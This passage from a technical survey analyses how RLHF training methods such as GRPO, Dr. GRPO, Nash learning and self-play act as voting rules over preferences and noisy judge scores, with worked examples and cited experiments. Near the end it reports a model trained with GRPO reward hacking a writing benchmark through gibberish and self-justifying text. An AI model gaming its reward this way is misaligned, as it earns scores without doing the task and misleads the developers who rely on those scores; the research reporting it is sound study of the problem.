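$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac{1}{4} W(x) - \ell\, W(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta}$$

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. If $x$ is the lottery and $y$ is that policy, the left side is at least zero, so the highest average utility is at most $\frac{1}{4\ell} = d(\eta)$ times the lottery's.

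The Borda winner does better than the best response against the comparison distribution, but it may not beat the best response directly. Gölz and colleagues therefore had to apply the inequality twice, which gave an upper bound of $d(\eta)^2$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this to $2d(\eta)$ for large $\eta$ and proved the same bound for Copeland.

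| $\eta$ | Maximal lotteries, $d(\eta)$ | Borda, 2025 bound | Borda and Copeland, 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

For large $\eta$ the 2026 bound is nearly tight, since both rules have cases with a distortion close to $\eta$. In the worst case, Borda-like reward learning is therefore about twice as bad as a maximal lottery. All of these bounds assume unlimited comparisons, the same $\eta$ for every user and no KL constraint.

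A worst-case gap of two is also a weak reason to prefer one rule on typical data. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites an older result by Weber that Borda maximizes average utility as the election grows, provided utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. Yet Borda's worst-case distortion is unbounded when choices are noise-free.

Gölz and colleagues found that reward learning does much worse in the comparison under a KL constraint. They constructed a case in which its distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$. Nearly all the comparison data in this case involve a response $c$ that the reference policy almost never writes. The fitted rewards of $a$ and $b$ then mostly reflect how each does against $c$, and they can rank the worse one higher. The constraint prevents the policy from moving to $c$, so it moves to the worse of $a$ and $b$. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains toward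 a maximal lottery, keeps its distortion guarantee of $d(\eta)$ because its opponents are subject to the same constraint.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the original paper, argues that the problem is the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, not reward learning itself. For a version that clips the rewards, the distortion grows as $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of KL strengths. Here $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. A 150-fold difference corresponds to a $B$ of only 5, so the distortion stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. If the two distributions match, the distortion is proportional to $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant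 factor.

This is a good defence of reward learning on fresh comparisons of the reference model's own responses, but a weaker one when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses. It also doesn't change the Borda order, since good average utility is compatible with ranking B above A in the 60/40 example.

A policy that is optimal on average can still serve some users poorly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the $d(\eta)$ guarantee to each of several possibly overlapping user groups by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. The paper tests the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone.

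GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO compute advantages from the fitted rewards and keep their order. In the 60/40 example, none of them can recover the fact that 60% of raters prefer A to B, because the rewards no longer contain it. Training on such a reward model starts from the Borda order under any of these advantage formulas, or from the Copeland order if the developer replaced each pair's labels with the majority label before fitting.

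## What group normalization does to fixed scores

Group normalization keeps the order of the rewards within each group, but a policy learns from the average over many groups. If the scores are noisy, this average can favour a response with a lower mean reward. Suppose for now that the judge reads each response alone, so that a response's reward does not depend on the rest of its group. The judge may still grade the same response 6 on one occasion and 8 on another.

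### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting a baseline $b$ that is independent of the response doesn't change the average update, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

RLOO's baseline meets this condition, and the Dr. GRPO advantage is $1 - 1/K$ times RLOO's, so the expected update under Dr. GRPO is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)]$$

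Vojnovic and Yun obtain the same factor. Both methods maximize expected reward, as the classical objective does, so they add no voting rule to the one already implicit in the rewards. If the scores are noisy, only each response's mean score matters.

### Dividing noise-free scores

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is harder to analyse, because a response's own reward affects the denominator. Take a response with reward $r$ and suppose the other $K-1$ rewards in its group have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. Its advantage works out to

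$$A = \frac{\sqrt{K-1}\,(r-\mu)}{\sqrt{Kv + (r-\mu)^2}}$$

The advantage $A$ increases with $r$, toward a ceiling of $\sqrt{K-1}$. If the other rewards are all equal, $A$ jumps from $-\sqrt{K-1}$ to $\sqrt{K-1}$ as $r$ passes them. So a response with a higher reward gets at least as large an advantage as one with a lower reward would get against the same opponents. This order still holds after averaging over all the opponents that the policy might produce.

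With noise-free scores, dividing by the standard deviation cannot reorder the responses to a prompt. In the 60/40 example, GRPO keeps the Bradley–Terry order, with B ahead of A, at every group size. The division does change the size of the gaps between scores. In a group of two, the higher score becomes +1 and the lower one −1, whether they originally differed by 0.01 or by 10.

### Noisy scores

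This loss of magnitude matters once scores are random. In groups of two, the expected advantage of $y$ against an opponent $y'$ is

$$\Pr(r > r') - \Pr(r < r')$$

With groups of two, GRPO favours the response that scores higher more often, even if its average score is lower. Suppose X always scores 0.6, while Y scores 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1.0 with probability 0.4. X outscores Y 60% of the time, so its expected advantage against Y is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and GRPO favours X. Dr. GRPO and RLOO favour Y because its mean reward is higher, at 0.7.

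Vojnovic and Yun show that, apart from constants, the reward part of GRPO's objective for groups of two is the same as in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains toward a maximal lottery. As the group grows, the sample mean and standard deviation settle at their true values, and the expected advantage of $y$ approaches

$$\frac{r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(y')]}{\sigma(\pi)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the mean reward of $y$ and $\sigma(\pi)$ is the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy. The denominator is the same for every response, so the large-group limit ranks by mean reward and favours Y.

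Even with a large group, GRPO can favour X if Y is rare. Suppose the policy almost always writes X and a group contains a single Y. All the other rewards are 0.6, so Y's advantage is $\sqrt{K-1}$ if it scores 1.0 and $-\sqrt{K-1}$ if it scores 0.5. Y's average advantage is $-0.2\sqrt{K-1}$, so training makes Y less likely even though its mean reward is higher. Working through the possible groups of eight shows that GRPO favours Y only when Y makes up more than about 23% of the policy's responses. Larger groups lower this threshold but never remove it. A policy may therefore stop producing a risky style of response that would have earned a higher average reward, because it produced that style too rarely during training.

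Noisy scores can even create a cycle. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, and each response's three scores are equally likely. All three responses average 5, but A outscores B in five of the nine possible score pairs, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five. With groups of two, GRPO's comparisons therefore form a Condorcet cycle, even though the judge gives each response just a single number.

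### Noise shared by the whole group

The large-group limit also assumes that each response's noise is independent. If one random event affects every score in the group, dividing by the standard deviation can change the outcome however large the group is.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of an event. The reward for stating $q$ was $\log q$ if the event happened and $\log(1-q)$ if it did not, and every response in a group faced the same outcome. If the true probability is $p$, the average reward is highest at $q = p$, because raising $q$ changes it at the rate

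$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

When all the responses in the group are close to some value $q$, their rewards have a spread proportional to $1/q$ if the event happens and to $1/(1-q)$ if it does not. Dividing by the spread cancels these factors and leaves a push of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which replaces an average over outcomes with a majority vote between them. For $p = 0.7$ the push is upward at every $q$, so the model should end up at the highest probability it can state.

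The experiments match this. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest available value, depending on which side of 0.5 the true probability was. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy barely changed (67% and 68%), since the accuracy of a yes-or-no answer depends only on which side of 0.5 the prediction is on. PPO and RLOO also gave well-calibrated predictions.

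### How GRPO's penalty mixes in the reference policy

When GRPO uses a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, that penalty also differs from the one in standard RLHF. GRPO estimates the KL divergence by averaging

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

over responses sampled from the policy before the update. This gives the right value on average, but Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. As a result, any response that keeps a positive probability when training settles satisfies

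$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

where $a(y)$ is its expected advantage under the final policy. Standard RLHF multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales.

GRPO's penalty suppresses poor responses much less than the exponential form does. Under GRPO's penalty, a response with an expected advantage of $-9\beta$ keeps a tenth of its reference probability, whereas an exponential factor of $e^{-9}$ would leave about 0.01% before rescaling. No response can keep an expected advantage of $\beta$ or more, because the formula would then require an infinite or negative probability.

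For a prompt with two possible answers, the formula has an exact solution. In groups of two, let $a$ be the answer that wins more often and $\gamma$ the difference between its chances of winning and losing. Then

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma} + \sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^2 + \frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\,\right]$$

With noise-free scores, $\gamma = 1$. Vojnovic and Yun give $\beta = 0.04$ as the default in a popular training library. At that value, if the better answer starts with a probability of 10%, it ends at 96.4% with groups of two and at 99.9% in the large-group limit. The size of the reward gap does not affect either result, whereas in standard RLHF a larger gap concentrates the policy more.

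Applying the same $\beta$ to X and Y, with a reference policy that writes each half the time, gives these final probabilities:

| Training scheme | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of two | 91% | 9% |
| GRPO, large-group limit | 5% | 95% |
| Expected reward with the standard KL penalty | 8% | 92% |

In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to using a penalty of weight $\beta\sigma(\pi)$. As the policy settles on one answer, $\sigma(\pi)$ usually shrinks, and the penalty weakens just when the policy has moved furthest. Dropping the division and correcting the penalty's gradient brings back the standard RLHF solution. (This analysis ignores GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy.)

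### Weights across prompts

Normalization also affects how much each prompt contributes to training. This matters because all prompts share the same model parameters, so improving performance on one prompt can worsen it on another.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the weights for rewards of 0 or 1. If $k$ of the $K$ responses are correct, the GRPO update is exactly

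$$\frac{\sqrt{k(K-k)}}{K}\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of $\log \pi$ over the correct and incorrect responses. Without the division, the first factor is squared. In large groups, a prompt with pass rate $p$ therefore has a weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO and $p(1-p)$ under Dr. GRPO.

| Pass rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
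| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A prompt with a 10% pass rate has 36% of the weight of a prompt with a 50% pass rate under Dr. GRPO, and 60% under GRPO. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average pass rate, whereas GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. Raising a pass rate from 5% to 6% therefore increases GRPO's objective more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

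They applied these weights to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the pass rates of Llama 3.1 8B. In the large-group limit, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0% in a simulated training run, because such problems often produce groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which provide no training signal. For the same problems and group size, 44% of groups would be unanimous.

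Extra weight on hard prompts may be useful if the rewards are accurate. In the same simulation, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% without the division. With a learned judge, though, a small spread may be only noise between equally good responses, and dividing by it scales that noise up to match a real difference in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when a Bradley–Terry model supplied the rewards, but made little difference on mathematics with exact 0-or-1 rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect on grade-school mathematics. A model with one billion parameters reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that dropped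 the divisions by response length and standard deviation.

### Weights across groups of raters

The same weights apply when prompts come from groups of users with different ideas of a good response. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equally large user groups. The policy satisfies the first group 90% of the time, the second 10% and the third 50%. The average size of a GRPO advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00, so the third group has the most influence on training. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would make the imbalance worse, with average sizes of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.50.

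Their variant, P-GRPO, uses the mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of all the rewards seen so far for user group $g$, instead of those of the current responses:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

P-GRPO does not correct the imbalance in Wang and colleagues' own example, although they present it as a correction. If every prompt in a user group has the same pass rate, the historical mean and standard deviation equal the values that GRPO already estimates from a large set of responses, so the weights are still 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. P-GRPO differs from GRPO when prompts within a user group vary in difficulty or when few responses are available for each prompt. For example, if all the responses to a prompt succeed, they receive a positive advantage instead of zero. Because $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ barely depend on the current responses, P-GRPO also ranks responses by mean reward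 even in groups of two responses, so it would favour Y over X.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B predicted which film a person would watch next. The researchers sorted people into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalized by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

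P-GRPO's gain in accuracy was statistically significant, but the gap between clusters narrowed by only about a point, so most of the benefit was a general improvement rather than a transfer of influence to neglected users. Assigning people to clusters at random removed the gain, so the clusters did matter. P-GRPO's reviews and music descriptions were generally closer to the reference texts than GRPO's, although its book reviews scored slightly worse on one measure of word overlap.

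### Ranks instead of scores

Another approach is to discard the size of the scores deliberately. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that reward models learn from comparisons and are therefore better at ordering responses than at measuring the distance between them. Their method spaces the advantages evenly by rank, like the listwise reward described earlier, but the ranking comes from separate scores and the values run from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. This amounts to

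$$A_i = 4w_i - 2$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the other responses in the group that response $i$ beats, which is its Borda score within the group. Scores of 9, 4, 3 and 0 earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 Borda points, which GOPO turns into advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. GRPO would give 1.54, 0, −0.31 and −1.23, which preserves the large lead of the first response.

The reward model's own ranking is the only ballot here, so B still comes first in the 60/40 example. With noisy scores, GOPO behaves in groups of every size as GRPO does in groups of two. A response's expected advantage depends only on how often it outscores another response drawn from the current policy, so GOPO always favours X over Y. This rule is reasonable if Y's occasional score of 1.0 is a judging error, but a poor choice if Y really is excellent 40% of the time.

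Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight. For the largest model, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's summaries in 52% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the training step and the sampling temperature. On general conversation, the range was 46% to 59%. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

Some of that speed may come from larger updates rather than from using ranks. In a group of eight, the average squared GOPO advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues link larger gradients to faster training. If they are right, a higher learning rate might give GRPO part of the same benefit. GOPO's lead was smaller late in training for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose final win rates on summaries were between 49% and 54%.

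### Thresholds instead of ranks

A judge that grades from 1 to 10 provides more than a ranking, but its grades may be unreliable. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) had one model grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times per response. The median agreement between the 16 rankings was 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means rankings with nothing in common. In the worst cases, the same response received grades near both ends of the grading scale.

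ODRPO splits a grade into a series of yes-or-no questions: did the response score at least 2, at least 3, and so on? It normalizes the answers to each question separately and adds up the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if the response scored at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\sigma^{(k)}$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that question. Questions with the same answer for every response contribute nothing. An extreme grade therefore cannot shrink the differences between all the other responses the way it does under GRPO.

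In groups of two, exactly one response passes each threshold between the two grades. Each of these thresholds contributes +1 to the higher response and −1 to the lower one, so the advantage is the difference in grades. With groups of two, ODRPO favours Y over X even when Y is rare, a case where GRPO fails at every group size. In larger groups, ODRPO does not follow mean reward exactly, because a one-point difference counts for more at a threshold that few or nearly all responses pass. In a group of eight, a point that separates one response from the other seven counts about 1.5 times as much as one that splits the group evenly.

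Patel and colleagues also prove that GRPO has no overall objective when there are three or more possible scores. In their counterexample, which uses groups of two and scores of 1, 2 and 3, the expected updates are not the gradient of any function, so training does not steadily increase any single quantity. ODRPO does have an objective, which in large groups is the sum over thresholds of $\arcsin\sqrt{P_k}$, where $P_k$ is the probability of scoring at least $k$. This guarantee of an objective does not extend to the version with the best average results, because that version weights the thresholds by the group's median score. The experiments also normalized the final advantages across each batch, which breaks the guarantee.

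The gains over GRPO were modest. The best version of ODRPO raised the average score across tests of factual grounding, conversation and instruction-following from 46.9% to 48.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 44.9% for Qwen3-4B. The headline improvement of 14.8% compares ODRPO with MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward, on the factual test alone, where the score rose from 14.2% to 16.3%.

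*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) handles unreliable scores by assigning each one an uncertainty interval and giving less weight to comparisons between uncertain scores. This can reverse the sign of an advantage. When the scores are exact, the method reduces to Dr. GRPO.

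## Rewards from comparisons inside the group

GRPO averages the scores of the responses in a group, but a judge that only compares responses doesn't give them individual scores. The usual solution is to reward each response for beating the others in its group. The policy has already generated these, so the comparisons don't require any extra responses.

### A Borda score with moving opponents

In the simplest version, the judge compares every pair in a group of $K$, and a response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

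$$w_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

Suppose $y_i$ happens to be a particular response $y$. The other responses are independent samples from the current policy $\pi$, so $y$ has the same chance of beating each of them, and

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i \mid y_i = y] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = W_\pi(y)$$

A response's expected reward is its win rate against the current policy. This is the Borda score formula with the policy in place of the fixed comparison distribution, so a response's opponents change whenever the policy does.

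Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the win rates in a group always average one half. Subtracting the mean leaves $w_i - \frac{1}{2}$, and the expected Dr. GRPO update at every group size is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(W_\pi(y) - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The average reward can't show whether training is working, because a policy always wins half its comparisons against itself. This fact is a special case of an identity for group-dependent rewards that comes up later.

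Dividing by the standard deviation matters less here than it does for scores. If the judge ranks the group without ties or cycles, the win rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation depends only on the group size. Cycles reduce the spread. When the verdicts on three responses form a cycle, every win rate is one half and the model learns nothing. If a fourth response loses to all three, the win rates are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, and the loser's GRPO advantage is −1.73. Without the cycle, the last of four ranked responses would get −1.34. GRPO therefore scales up the signal from groups with partly cyclic verdicts.

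### The 60/40 example under a multiplicative update

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an idealized form of this training for language models. Each step multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate, then rescales:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta W_{\pi_t}(y)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. In the 60/40 example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the current shares of A, B and C, with identical responses counting as ties. Then

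$$W_\pi(A) - W_\pi(B) = 0.1a + 0.1b - 0.4c = 0.1 - 0.5c$$

B gains on A while C's share is above 20%, and A gains on B once C's share falls below that. C always has a lower win rate than A, so C's share keeps shrinking relative to A's. Starting from equal shares with $\eta = 1$, the policy changes as follows.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 39.4% | 43.9% | 16.6% |
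| 6 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 77.4% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 96% | 4% | 0.0% |

Training ends at A, the Condorcet winner. If the opponents had stayed fixed at equal shares, the same update would have ended at B. B does well early on because it always beats C, but that advantage disappears along with C.

The starting point affects what a developer gets by stopping this idealized training early, but not where the training ends. If the policy starts with 5% A, 5% B and 90% C, at step 10 it produces B 76% of the time and A 11%. A doesn't overtake B until about step 32.

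Developers can get a similar effect by refitting a Bradley–Terry reward model often enough during training on comparisons of the current policy's responses. Once C becomes rare, the refitted model's Borda order changes from B first to A first.

### Circling a cycle

Now suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The win rates are

$$W_\pi(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{b-c}{2}, \qquad W_\pi(B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{c-a}{2}, \qquad W_\pi(C) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{a-b}{2}$$

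When A, B and C have equal shares, each has an expected reward of one half and the policy does not change. If A becomes more common, C gains because it beats A. Once C is common, B gains, and once B is common, A gains again.

With infinitely small steps, the product $abc$ stays constant, because $\ln(abc)$ changes at a rate proportional to $(b-c)+(c-a)+(a-b) = 0$. The product is largest at equal shares and falls to zero as any response disappears, so these loops close and the policy circles the balanced mixture forever.

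With steps of any real size, the loops widen. Each update divides $abc$ by $Z^3$, where

$$Z = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\eta(W_\pi(y) - 1/2)}$$

The exponents average to zero under $\pi$, and the exponential function is convex, so $Z$ is greater than 1 unless all three win rates are equal. The product therefore shrinks at every step. With $\eta = 0.5$, a policy near the balanced mixture completes a loop in about 44 steps and ends up 57% further from that mixture than it started.

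With a language model, a response may become so rare that it never appears in a group, and training then can't bring it back. If C disappears from the samples while A and B remain, the policy will settle on A, although C would beat A every time.

### Why equilibria are maximal lotteries

Comparing a policy with an opponent defines a two-player game in which each side picks a policy and tries to win the comparison. A policy $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium if no response beats it more than half the time:

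$$W_{\pi^*}(y) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } y$$

A mixture of responses has a win rate equal to the average of theirs, so if no single response beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time, no mixture does either. This makes $\pi^*$ a maximal lottery by definition. The condition must also hold for responses that the policy never writes. In the 60/40 example, a policy that writes only B will keep writing only B, but it isn't an equilibrium, because A beats it 60% of the time and even a small share of A would grow.

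Swamy and colleagues call the maximal lottery a minimax winner and propose an algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), to find it. Earlier methods trained two competing policies, but SPO needs only one because the game is symmetric. Two copies of a learning algorithm that start from the same policy face the same opponent, receive the same rewards and make the same update, so they remain identical.

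Swamy and colleagues prove that if the learning algorithm has no regret, the average of the policies from all $T$ training steps approaches a maximal lottery. No regret means that the gap between the algorithm's average reward and that of the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. The multiplicative update meets this condition if $\eta$ is chosen to suit the length of training, and the error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee covers only the average policy, so the final policy may still be circling.

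They also prove a faster rate, proportional to $1/T$, for cases with a clear winner. The simple form of this result requires one response to beat all the others by more than some margin, while the others beat each other by no more than that margin. The 60/40 example doesn't qualify, because B beats C by much more than A beats either of them.

The SPO experiments used small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. When the combined preferences of three groups of raters formed a cycle over three options, SPO learned the maximal lottery almost exactly, whereas a policy trained with a continually updated reward model settled on a single option. In another test, each final position of a four-legged robot lost to positions a little further around a circle, so no direction was best. During training, the robot's final position moved around in full circles, and its behaviour was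 close to the balanced solution only when averaged over training.

SPO did less well when the verdicts were noisy. It matched the reward model on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

### Getting the final policy to converge

Developers deploy one policy, and averaging thousands of saved language models is impractical. A KL penalty can make the final policy converge instead of the average. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe the version of the game that Nash learning from human feedback uses, in which each player also pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

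$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{W_{\pi^*}(y)/\beta}$$

This is the classical solution, except that the response's win rate against the policy itself replaces the reward. Several algorithms aim to reach this solution, including Nash-MD, from the original work on Nash learning, and the later methods MPO and EGPO.

The penalty stabilizes the rock-paper-scissors example. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and each update includes the penalty with $\beta = 0.05$, a loop near the balanced mixture shrinks by 46% per lap instead of growing by 57%.

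The drawback is that the regularized equilibrium usually differs from the maximal lottery. In the 60/40 example with an equal-shares reference and $\beta = 0.05$, it gives A 82.8%, B 14.6% and C 2.6%. This is close to the maximal lottery, and always writing A would beat it only 51.7% of the time. But a strong penalty keeps C common, which helps B. A and B become equally likely when C's probability is $c = 0.2$, at $\beta = 0.3/\ln 2 \approx 0.43$, and any stronger penalty puts B ahead of A. With a penalty that large, training toward a game equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the Condorcet winner is the most likely output.

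Optimistic updates avoid this bias. They assume that the policy's next change will resemble its last one and adjust for it in advance:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\,[2W_{\pi_t}(y) - W_{\pi_{t-1}}(y)]}$$

In rock-paper-scissors with $\eta = 0.5$, this small change makes a loop near the balanced mixture shrink by 37% per lap without a KL penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that after an initial phase, the policy's distance from an equilibrium falls by at least a constant factor per step. The result applies to the final policy if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability and the step size satisfies $\eta L < \frac{1}{2}$, where $L$ is the largest gap between any pairwise probability and one half.

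The second condition is restrictive for language models. It fails whenever some possible response is too poor to belong in any maximal lottery, as in the 60/40 example, whose only equilibrium is A. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that requires only a unique equilibrium, so it covers this example. Even when the new theorem applies, the convergence rate it guarantees is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With a thousand responses, that factor is at most one in a billion. Convergence may be much faster than this in practice.

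For the final policy to come within $\delta$ of equilibrium, MPO needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ steps, EGPO needs $1/\delta$, and the optimistic update needs $\log(1/\delta)$. This distance is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy exceeds one half. The logarithmic rate leaves out constants that depend on the preferences, so it doesn't mean the optimistic update is always faster.

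All these methods use only average win rates, which can be the same for a response that divides raters and one that everyone finds mildly acceptable. Horwitz and colleagues modify the game to also account for how much the policy's results vary across opponents. They prove that training a single policy is still enough. In their experiments, safety improved with no statistically significant drop in the preference win rate.

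### Full and sampled win rates in practice

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, train the image generator FLUX.1-dev on the full win rate. For each prompt, the model produces eight images, a judge compares all 28 pairs, and each image's win rate replaces its score in GRPO. This was meant to fix the problem discussed earlier, in which dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies tiny differences between scores. With scores as the reward, ratings kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated.

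To separate the effect of the rule from that of the judge, they also trained a version that turned the original scores into win rates, with the higher score winning each comparison.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

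Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilizing factor. Their sample images support this: converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark images. But the conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained over using the scores directly on UniGenBench, and 0.85 of the 3.25 gained on GenEval. The rest came with the change of judge, since the new judge was a different model and also compared images in pairs.

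Win rates also don't prevent tiny differences from being magnified. Eight nearly identical images that the judge ranks consistently receive the same advantages as eight images of very different quality. Win rates do stop a large score gap from counting for more than a small one.

Randomly reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92. The theory helps to explain the small drop, because such noise changes a win rate of $W$ to $0.1 + 0.8W$, which weakens the signal but reverses no majority and leaves the equilibrium unchanged. A judge with a systematic bias could reverse majorities and change the equilibrium, so the test provides little evidence about that case.

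Comparing all pairs of eight images took 7 seconds of judging per training step, while scoring each image separately took 3 seconds. With 16 images per prompt, the times were 22 and 5 seconds.

Another approach is to compare each response with a single opponent. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks one response at random from the group as a reference. The others get an advantage of +1 if they beat it and −1 if they don't, so a response's expected advantage is $2W_\pi(y) - 1$. This has the same direction as the full win rate but needs only $K-1$ comparisons. It is noisier, and the noise is shared across the group, because a weak reference gives almost every other response +1.

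To limit that problem, Jia and colleagues discard a group if the absolute value of its summed advantages exceeds 60% of the group size, which also changes the voting rule. A consistently ranked group of 16 is kept only if its reference ranks between 5th and 13th. The top four responses beat every such reference, so training does not favor the best response over the fourth best.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-32B-Base to write in Chinese. On the researchers' own test set, Writing-Zero scored 3.84 and GRPO with a scalar reward model scored 2.83. GRPO scored higher on the public WritingBench (8.87 against 8.29), but the researchers attribute this to reward hacking, since some of its responses had become gibberish. GRPO's responses also averaged 417 units of self-justifying explanation, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero.

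The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar one on the researchers' writing comparisons (57.5% against 64.7% on creative writing), so better judgment can't explain its better results. It may have been harder to exploit, but the experiment changed the judge and the training algorithm together. When Jia and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model, human raters preferred the new method's response on 28 prompts and the scalar-reward model's on 18, and saw no difference on 120. The difference between 28 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

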